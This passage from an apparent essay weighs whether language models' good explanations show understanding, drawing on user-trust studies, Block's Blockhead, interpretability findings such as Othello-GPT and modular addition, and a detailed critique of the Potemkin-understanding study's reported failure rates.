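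Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation or none.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
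|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support a weaker conclusion. One-sided explanations made people accept many more right answers but raised acceptance of wrong answers only from 54.2% to 58.0%. That increase could easily be chance, since each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Written reasoning did not increase acceptance of wrong answers. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation.

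The participants' ratings are better evidence for the sceptic. 83% of the time, people said the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the written reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after seeing the answers, so they could not have recorded how the first model reached those answers. Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes such explanations satisfying to read, but they did not test this.

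Other evidence shows that explanations can help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. When people saw a model's explanations with its answers, they agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw the answers alone. Explanations by human experts helped less than the model's. The results may differ from those for the engineering problems partly because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the question.

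Ratings also depend on qualities other than truth. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations of automated recommendations got higher ratings from both people (a correlation of 0.458) and language models (0.506), so replacing human raters with models would not remove the preference for length. The human raters also favored a set of explanations whose claims about users' tastes and the system's workings could not have been factually correct. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026), though, cites a study in which people often preferred models' explanations to experts' because the models' were more concise. It also cites research in which models often answered programming questions incorrectly, but users sometimes preferred their answers because they were well written.

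Specialists may be harder to impress than laypeople. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a plausible but hypothetical example of a medical explanation whose technical terms convince a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security specialists gave models' explanations of rules for detecting network attacks average usefulness ratings between 3.00 and 3.10 out of 5. These scores are lukewarm, but no laypeople rated the same explanations, so we cannot tell whether the specialists were stricter.

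### Where Ion and the models differ

Ion can talk only about Homer. *Calliope and Ourania* reads the dialogue as ridiculing a rhapsode who thinks he is omniscient because he knows Homer by heart. A language model will explain Hesiod and Archilochus as readily as Homer, so Socrates would have to change his argument from Ion's narrow range before using it against a model. A sceptic can fairly reply that breadth is less impressive in a model, because its training text covers Hesiod too, but the sceptic then has to find some failure in the model other than Ion's inability to discuss other poets.

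The specialist argument is also harder to apply to a model. Ion claims to know generalship from studying Homer. A model's training text includes Homer, but also what doctors, engineers and soldiers have written about their own work. The model may still lack their expertise, but it has much better sources than Ion had.

Another difference is that Ion recites a fixed text, while a model generates new sentences. This difference has limited importance because a model's explanations are more like a rhapsode's speeches about Homer than his recitation. Varshney (2025), in *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era*, compares language models with the illiterate epic singers whom Milman Parry and Albert Lord studied in Yugoslavia. These singers composed as they performed, using stock phrases that fit the meter. They resemble a model more than a reciter does, but composing new lines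 doesn't require knowledge of the subject. A singer could describe a hero putting on his armor in lines nobody had sung before without knowing how to fight.

The most useful difference is that researchers can test models on a very large scale, while Socrates has only one conversation with Ion. Steyvers and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on 14,042 questions to choose 350 for their experiments. Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times, changing one detail and starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. Højer proposes measuring how much a model's probabilities change when someone rewords a text without changing its logic. For example, swapping the order of Nestor's advice about the left-hand and right-hand horses would not change a good explanation of how to make the turn.

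Tests like these can find failures that a single good explanation would hide, and some researchers have reported models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. But a large test can also mislead, because if the questions and answers were in the training text, a model might get thousands right from memory, just as Ion can recite thousands of lines.

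## The case that good explanations are evidence of understanding

Many philosophers think being able to explain a subject is part of understanding it. Sceptics see a looser connection and treat an explanation as a symptom of understanding. A symptom can mislead because something else may have caused it, just as a rash may be caused by something other than measles.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

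The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes how philosophers such as Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt came to define understanding by what it enables people to do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Someone who has only accepted a few true statements about engines may be unable to do either.

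Alison Hills gives a detailed version of this view in "Understanding Why" (2016). Suppose a man believes it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. If he has only taken this on trust, he may have little idea how the duty and the reason are connected. Hills argues that to understand why giving is right, he must also be able to use that connection in his own reasoning. She lists six abilities, which the table applies to Nestor's advice about the turning-post.

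| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow a charioteer who explains why the right-hand horse needs the goad |
| Explain it in one's own words | Say that this horse is on the outside of the turn and has farther to run |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hear that the right-hand horse has farther to run, and conclude that it needs the goad |
| Draw a similar conclusion in a new case | Hear that the course turns right, and conclude that the left-hand horse needs the goad |
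| Give the reason for the conclusion | Hear that the right-hand horse needs the goad, and say why |
| Give the reason in a new case | Hear that a driver goaded the left-hand horse, and suggest that he was turning right |

On this account, a woman who explains the advice in her own words is exercising part of her understanding, just as a woman who swims a length is exercising her ability to swim. But one explanation displays only one or two of the six abilities. It is evidence of the rest but not proof, as a length of a heated pool doesn't prove that she could cope in the sea. The phrase "in one's own words" excludes a pupil who recites a memorized commentary.

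Other philosophers share Hills's view that explanation is part of understanding. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports considerable agreement that understanding why something is so includes the abilities to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. Many philosophers infer that understanding is a kind of know-how, like riding a bicycle. Sullivan disagrees, and holds that ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same abilities. If she is right, someone who has never driven a chariot could still understand Nestor's advice, which would also strengthen the case that language models can understand what they explain.

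Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand what they cannot explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Zagzebski thinks understanding comes with an ability to give reasons. It would be odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can't explain anything about it. Stephen Grimm, however, thinks people can understand something without being able to put it into words. If he is right, a failure to explain is weaker evidence against understanding than Socrates assumed when he questioned the poets.

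*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), which Grimm co-wrote, applies these definitions to machines. It describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

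Anyone who thinks understanding is just a high score must say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who treats the score as evidence can look inside the programs and prefer EQUATION. A supporter of the ability view can also prefer EQUATION, by asking both programs about a time missing from the table. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 30.6 meters and LOOK-UP gives no answer.

### New questions and the lookup table

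The same test works on speakers. If someone gives fitting answers to follow-up questions that combine things no text has combined before, they cannot be reciting.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an imaginary machine, Blockhead, that converses by looking up its replies and, Block concludes, "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep those replies consistent, they might use the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

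Block considers the objection that the list would be too long. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But someone who wants to know whether an actual speaker understands tides can ignore this machine, because it would not fit in the universe.

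Similar arithmetic limits how much a language model could recite. By Block's figures, there are 10^30 possible sequences of two meaningful sentences. A training text of 100 trillion words has at most 10^14 places where one could begin, so it could contain at most one in 10^16 of them. But people don't choose sentences at random, and thousands have asked why there are two tides a day. The argument from novelty therefore applies only when the questioner takes care to ask something unusual.

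For example, suppose Nestor's two horses run one meter apart and go halfway round the post. How much farther does the outside horse run? If the inside horse is r meters from the post, the answer is π(r + 1) − πr = π, or about 3.1 meters. Would a tighter turn make the difference larger? It would not, because r cancels out, though Nestor's emphasis on hugging the post might suggest otherwise. A tighter turn only makes the same 3.1 meters a larger share of the distance.

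Textbooks use the same geometry to explain the staggered start on a running track, but a speaker who has read about running tracks still has to recognize that it applies to horses. Recognizing this is one of Hills's six abilities. If the speaker can also say what changes when three horses run abreast, he is very unlikely to be repeating a commentary on Homer.

Several answers of this kind are much better evidence than one. In the earlier illustrative figures, a model was 4.7 times as likely to give a good explanation of a subject missing from its training text if it understood the subject. Three independent good explanations would be about 100 times as likely if the model understood the subject, and would raise our confidence from 50% to 99%. But the answers would not be fully independent, because a shortcut that works for one question may also work for the next.

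A reply is good evidence of understanding only if it would have been wrong for a slightly different question, so new sentences alone prove very little. Block describes a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It can reply this way to sentences nobody has typed before, but only because the reply suits almost any remark about a father. The octopus's praise for the coconut catapult worked for the same reason.

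A speaker might also get new answers from someone else during the conversation. Block imagines a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. Jones plays brilliantly in positions that nobody has seen before, but the grandmasters do the thinking. A language model that cannot search the internet has nobody to consult. It has only the numbers set during training, and they cannot store an answer to every possible question.

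So the model must work out some of its answers, though the argument doesn't show how. Block himself thinks intelligence depends partly on what happens inside a system. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. But if every reply makes sense, it is hard to say what a judge could find wrong with the behavior during the hour.

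Block also imagines a computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. It could answer new questions without any list, but Block thinks it would not be intelligent. This example is less convincing than the list, because the computer would have to reproduce each step of the philosopher's reasoning to get her answers.

### Evidence from inside the models

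Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can examine a language model's calculations directly, which nobody could do with Ion. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings from this field to argue that models have some forms of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three levels of it.

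The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers look for "features", patterns in these numbers that grow stronger when the text is about a particular thing. Many features overlap in the same numbers, so researchers at Anthropic separated them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each list using only a few features.

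One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated strongly when the model received the bridge's name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", the equivalent in other languages, or a photograph, and it reached full strength only for this bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affected the model's output, though Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still debate how reliably sparse autoencoders find a model's real features.

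Beckmann and Queloz call the next level state-of-the-world understanding, which means keeping track of facts. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. In Othello, players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own color. The researchers held back from training a quarter of all possible games, those that follow one of the opening moves, and the model still made legal moves in them.

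To find out how, Li's team trained separate programs, called probes, to work out the board position from the model's internal numbers. The best probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares. Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes worked when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. When Li's team changed the model's internal record of a disc from black to white, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was evidently using the record to choose its moves.

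The highest level, principled understanding, means grasping the rule behind many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small model to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The model soon got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the new ones right too.

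The researchers found that the model had come to treat numbers as angles. It adds a and b by rotating through one angle and then the other, and gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the rotation then ends where it started. The number k sets how fast the angle grows. When k is small, answers close to the right one score almost as high, and when k is large, those answers score badly but some distant ones score well. The model solves both problems by adding the scores for five values of k. Two values, chosen for illustration, are enough to show how this works for 55 + 71.

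| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

This method works for sums the model has never seen, so the model has gone from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION.

These findings refute the claim that training a model to predict the next token can only teach it to repeat its training text. They are weaker evidence that a chatbot understands what it explains. The adding model and Othello-GPT each did one narrow task and explained nothing, and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge shows that Claude could recognize the bridge, not that it knew how suspension bridges stay up. Beckmann and Queloz also cite research that traced how larger models plan poems and reach medical diagnoses, tasks closer to what explanations require.

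### A patchwork of shortcuts

A sceptic can reply that researchers have selected a few tidy structures from among many shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz largely agree. They call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare its output to the verdict of an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by several routes at once. One estimates that the total is near 92 and another determines that it ends in 5, which together give 95. The model describes a different method when people ask, however. Othello-GPT also uses rules of thumb for particular squares, and near the end of a game it seems to rely less on its record of the board. Chen and colleagues mention a model trained on taxi routes. It predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

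Shortcuts can also override a better method. Beckmann and Queloz describe two arguments that they count as valid. In the first, all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits. In the second, all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. Researchers found that models are less likely to accept the second argument. The models contained a mechanism that followed the logic correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the strange content overrode it.

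Still, models do not rely only on shortcuts. Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model then became worse at reciting passages and answering questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. If its reasoning had depended on the same memorized material, that ability should have declined as well.

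People take shortcuts too. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 surely understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that cover many cases. A supporter of the ability view might answer that a patchwork of shortcuts would be good enough if it handled every case, because only the results matter. But a patchwork makes it riskier to infer from one good explanation that the next will be good, because a different mechanism may produce the next one. Beckmann and Queloz concede that even broad success cannot show whether a model relies on principles or on many shortcuts.

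### Experience and contact with the world

Some philosophers think understanding requires experience, so neither the answers nor the mechanisms would settle whether a speaker understands. In *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, McSweeney discusses "phenomenal understanding" using the example of Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the science of color but has always lived in a black-and-white laboratory. When Mary first sees a red rose, she grasps what it is for a rose to be red, even if she learns no new fact.

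Mary could have given an excellent lecture on the color red the day before she first saw it, so the same lecture a day later would not be evidence that she had seen it. In terms of Bayes' rule, a good explanation is equally likely with or without this kind of understanding, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the explanation should not change our confidence. A bad lecture would not be evidence that she hadn't seen red, either.

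Explanations are just as uninformative if understanding requires the right kind of contact with the world. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex. It has never met another woman, Alex B., who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Anything it says about Alex would fit Alex B. equally well. If we think it understands only Alex, we are judging by its history, which no explanation of Alex's problems could reveal.

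Philosophers disagree about whether language models have the right history. Some argue that models are connected to strawberries through the people who wrote about strawberries, many of whom had seen and eaten them. Others say a model would need its own senses, or the communicative intentions that Bender and Koller's octopus lacked.

Experience matters more for understanding some subjects than others. Plausibly, nobody fully understands grief without having felt something like it, but people understand tides without having felt the moon pull on the sea. Feeling that you understand something is also a poor guide to whether you do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often think they know how a helicopter gets off the ground when they are badly mistaken.

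### What experiments could show

If understanding is a set of abilities, experiments can test for it, because the two sides expect different results. If a model's good explanations come from understanding, the same knowledge should support its other abilities. A model that explains a rhyme scheme correctly should usually be able to write a verse in it and notice when someone else's verse breaks it. When it explains the scheme incorrectly, it should tend to make the matching mistake in its own verse.

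A sceptic has no reason to expect a model that explains something well to be able to do it. If the model imitates explanations from one part of its training text and verses from another, it could explain a rhyme scheme perfectly and then fail to use it. This should happen most often with subjects for which the text contains many explanations but few examples of the skill in use. The model should also do worse as the wording of a question becomes less familiar, even when the problem is no harder.

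Researchers could also change a model's internal record of a fact, as they did with the Othello discs. If the model's explanation and its use of the fact draw on the same record, both should change. If only the explanation changed, that would support the sceptic.

A model may explain and use sonnets well just because its training text contains many sonnets and many essays about them. A match between the two abilities therefore proves little unless researchers also test less common forms. Failures can mislead too, because a person who understands the rules of a sonnet may still write a bad one. The most informative tasks are ones that would be easy for anyone able to give the explanation.

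## Does a correct explanation go with correct use?

We normally expect a person who explains a concept correctly to be able to use it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that when a human expert explains why a solution works, people typically take this as evidence that the expert understands the causes. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same inference is safe for language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which are façades with nothing behind them.

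### A rhyme that doesn't rhyme

Their first example comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. When the researchers asked it what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem about a lonely cat in winter, with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost".

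"Frost" and "lost" already rhyme, so the missing word has to rhyme with "out". "About" would have worked, but GPT-4o filled in "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

"Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the nearest line endings instead of following the scheme. It could state the rule and could tell that "soft" doesn't rhyme with the word the scheme required. Those two abilities are enough to reject "soft", but GPT-4o didn't combine them when it filled the gap.

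### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues give a formal definition of this kind of failure. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones.

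A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts in X that meets this condition:

if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets every keystone question right must have the right interpretation of the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every keystone question right but interprets the concept wrongly, so that f ≠ f*. Each text it misinterprets is a potemkin.

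Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven, and others think any three lines make a haiku. The table shows which texts count as haikus under each interpretation.

| Interpretation | The definition "lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | No | No | Yes |
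| Person who accepts any three lines | No | Yes | Yes |
| A possible model | Yes | No | Yes |

Among the people, only those with the correct interpretation accept the definition, so the definition alone is a keystone set. If a person gives it, an examiner doesn't need to ask anything else. But the model in the last row also accepts the definition, and it is wrong about both poems.

An exam can therefore be valid for people and invalid for models. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions someone could ask about a subject, but that is enough to test people because their mistakes are predictable. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models make mistakes that people never make, the examiners had no reason to include questions that would catch those mistakes. A model that gets 95% on one sample of exam questions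 should get about 95% on another, but its score may be a poor predictor of how well it will do anything else.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones work for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. It would be enough if every interpretation a model might have were also one a person might have. There is some evidence against even this weaker condition, since *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* cites research in which models' coding mistakes differed systematically from people's.

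The formal definition is strict, because a single wrong verdict makes f different from f*. Under this definition, a poet who once miscounted a syllable would not have the correct interpretation of a haiku. So how often models fail is more informative than the fact that they sometimes do.

### How the researchers tested the models

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the Shakespearean sonnet, and nine came from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices. The other 11 were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it.

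The researchers treated the definition of each concept as its keystone. They asked every model to define every concept, graded the 224 definitions themselves, and then set three kinds of task:

- **Classify:** decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- **Generate:** produce an example that meets certain conditions, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
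- **Edit:** change an example so that it fits the concept or no longer fits it, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

For the classification task, the researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions that were too recent to be in the models' training text. Economics PhD students supplied the examples from game theory. The examples of biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority opinion was treated as the right answer.

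### The results, with and without doubling

The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). The potemkin rate measures how often a model failed at a task involving a concept it had defined correctly. Overall, it was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. Someone who guessed would get half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1, which gives the reported figure of 0.55.

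| Model | Reported classification rate | Actual classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 27.0% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33.0% | 62% | 52% |
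| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The caption to the results mentions doubling only for classification, so halving all three rates would make the models look much better than they were. The detailed figures confirm that the generation rate wasn't doubled. GPT-4o's failure rate for generation in game theory was 0.78, or seven of nine concepts. If the researchers had doubled that rate, GPT-4o would have failed on three and a half concepts, which is impossible.

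The main table in the conference version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44. This is probably a misprint, because the seven models' rates in that table average 0.55, and a table in the appendix also gives 0.55.

A correct definition was therefore weak evidence that a model could use the concept. Even if we assume that every wrong definition went with a failure to generate an example, a model was only about 1.15 times as likely to define a concept correctly when it could generate an example as when it couldn't. This is close to the illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a model explaining tides.

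However, the models used the concepts correctly more often than not, and their errors varied greatly by field. This table gives the seven models' average error rates, without doubling.

| Field | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models classified examples best in game theory, which we wouldn't expect if they simply didn't understand it. The generation tasks in game theory were hard for another reason. One was to make a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, that had a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. A person could understand this and still need several attempts with pencil and paper. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing results,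 so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that field.

The models had the opposite difficulty with biases. They usually wrote good examples, and Claude 3.5 made no errors in generating or editing them, but they misclassified about a third of the Reddit posts. Deciding whether a stranger's complaint about his girlfriend shows "naive cynicism" takes judgment, so a model that disagrees with two out of three psychologists has not necessarily misunderstood the term.

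Other failures are harder to excuse. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. Any length between 5 and 9 would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, but when asked for one, GPT-4o gave a length that didn't work.

Teachers often ask for more than a definition before they believe a student understands, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated stricter exams. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it passed the exam and then answered ten further classification questions correctly. The average score was 0.19 when the exam was only a definition and rose to 0.40 when it also included four classification questions. The researchers call this improvement modest, though the score more than doubled. Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a student with an 85% chance of getting each question right would meet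 it only about 20% of the time.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A person who thinks haikus have 5-8-5 syllables is wrong but consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had consistent misunderstandings like this or conflicting ideas of the same concept. They asked nine models, the original seven and two others, for five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one was a true example.

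Mancoridis and colleagues again doubled the raw rate and reported an overall incoherence score of 0.22, which means the models' answers were inconsistent about 11% of the time. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent 32% of the time, while those of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that generates reasoning before it answers, were inconsistent less than 2% of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 judged its own examples no better than chance.

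These results are also hard to reconcile with the formal definition of a potemkin. A function f gives each text one verdict, so no single f can describe GPT-4o using "soft" as a rhyme for "out" in one conversation and rejecting it in another. Such a model may be more accurately described as having several partial interpretations, with the wording of the request affecting which one it uses.

The researchers then extended this method to other subjects. They gave each model a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If the model got it right, they asked it to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. They also asked it to write subtly wrong answers, to check whether it simply marked every answer correct.

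In one example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, in which one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude answered that the two people were third cousins, but then graded its own answer as wrong.

The answer was right, because the brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. The mistake was in the grading, but it is still a mistake about cousins. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But if it gives a wrong answer and then approves it, the method misses both mistakes, which is why Mancoridis and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

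The lower bound of 0.62 is also a doubled figure. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. This is still high, but it doesn't mean the models misunderstood at least 62% of the questions, or even 31% of the concepts. A disagreement could come from a slip in arithmetic. Under the instructions, the model also had to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, and a grader that strict may fail an answer that shows a good grasp of the concept.

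The two measures can rank models differently. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was more consistent about its own examples than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, but its lower bound was higher (0.50 compared with 0.38). Reasoning seems to have helped with the simple examples, but it did not reduce disagreements on the harder questions.

### People who can state a law and misapply it

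Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples of the models' mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make them, but they did not give the tasks to people. Their judgment is plausible for the cat poem, but they chose their published examples to illustrate mistakes that people would not typically make. Without results for people, we can't tell how much of a 40% failure rate is due to the models rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

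The study also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it. Cramming for exams gives us reason to doubt this. A student who memorized the definition of a haiku the night before could give the same answers as the possible model in the haiku table, which accepted the definition and got both poems wrong. If such students exist, they belong in H, and the definition is not a keystone for people either.

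In 1985 the physicists Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes reported that university students kept many of their everyday beliefs about motion after a conventional mechanics course. In 1992 Hestenes and other colleagues published the Force Concept Inventory, a test that requires almost no calculation and offers common misconceptions as wrong answers.

One question is about a collision between a large truck and a small car. Under Newton's third law, when one object pushes another, the second pushes back with equal force. The truck and the car therefore exert equal forces on each other, although the collision affects the car more because it has less mass. Many students who can recite the law still answer that the truck exerts the greater force.

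So people, like language models, can state a law correctly and still fail to use it. But the physics students' mistakes also support part of the argument about keystones. The inventory could include plausible wrong answers because students' mistakes were predictable. A definition may be a poor keystone for Newton's laws, but a set of well-chosen questions about trucks and cars is a much better one.

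The student's mistake also differs from GPT-4o's. A student who believes that the truck pushes harder will probably defend that answer if a teacher asks about it, because the student has often seen large things flatten small ones. GPT-4o rejected its own rhyme as soon as someone asked about it. Its mistake looks more like a slip, such as writing "their" for "there", than a misconception, although we would worry about a person who made such slips in 40% of simple cases.

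Students can be inconsistent too, which makes the contrast less sharp. The education researcher Andrea diSessa argued that beginners have a loose collection of intuitions about motion, which different situations bring to mind, rather than a single mistaken theory. If diSessa is right, a physics student's ideas about motion may resemble the patchwork of shortcuts that some researchers find in language models.

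An earlier paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) by Peter West and colleagues, did compare models with people, but found a different kind of gap. It reported that models could match or beat people at producing text and images, yet did worse than people at choosing between answers or answering questions about what they had produced. The models are now very old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Models showed a similar pattern in the potemkin study, where they wrote examples of a bias more reliably than they recognized one.

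### Evidence from newer models

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun on current models, so we don't know what their potemkin rates would be. Several related studies with different tests give some indication.

*KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on questions in Korean that required the same knowledge but increasingly difficult applications of it. The researchers supplied that knowledge with each question, so the models did not have to remember it. On questions of medium difficulty, all but one of the models got between 83.3% and 100% right. On the hardest questions, accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. When the researchers also explained how to apply the knowledge, every model's accuracy on the hardest questions rose, by 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points.

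Knowing the relevant facts was therefore not enough to answer the hardest questions, though some models came much closer than others. People would also find it harder to apply a fact in a complicated case than in a simple one, so the decline alone doesn't show that the models only seemed to understand.

Similar caution applies to *CNeo-Bench* (2026), which tested models on new Chinese words. The models often described a word correctly but failed to produce the original form it came from. In the worst category, this happened in 38.9% of cases for Kimi-K2.5 and 57.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An English equivalent would be explaining what a laser is without knowing that the word stands for "light amplification by stimulated emission of radiation". Many people who understand lasers don't know this. The models may have lacked only a piece of information, which the researchers suggest was missing from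 the training data.

In *CORE* (2025), researchers took mathematics exercises that GPT-4o had got wrong because of conceptual errors and asked it to describe the concept involved. In most cases, it correctly and fully described the concept it had misapplied. But because the researchers started with exercises it had failed, their results don't show how often GPT-4o misapplies concepts it can define correctly.

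Models can also misjudge a definition because they fill in what it leaves out. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers removed a crucial part of some definitions and asked models whether the definitions were correct. One term was "standby redundancy", which means having a spare component ready to take over if the main one fails. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both using reasoning, accepted the incomplete definition. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 restored the missing part about the main component failing, but it still classified the definition as correct. Models that answered without reasoning detected the omission.

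GPT-5.2 evidently had the right idea of standby redundancy but failed to check the actual wording, much as a tired proofreader reads what a sentence should say rather than what it says. Counting this mistake as a failure to understand the concept would be misleading.

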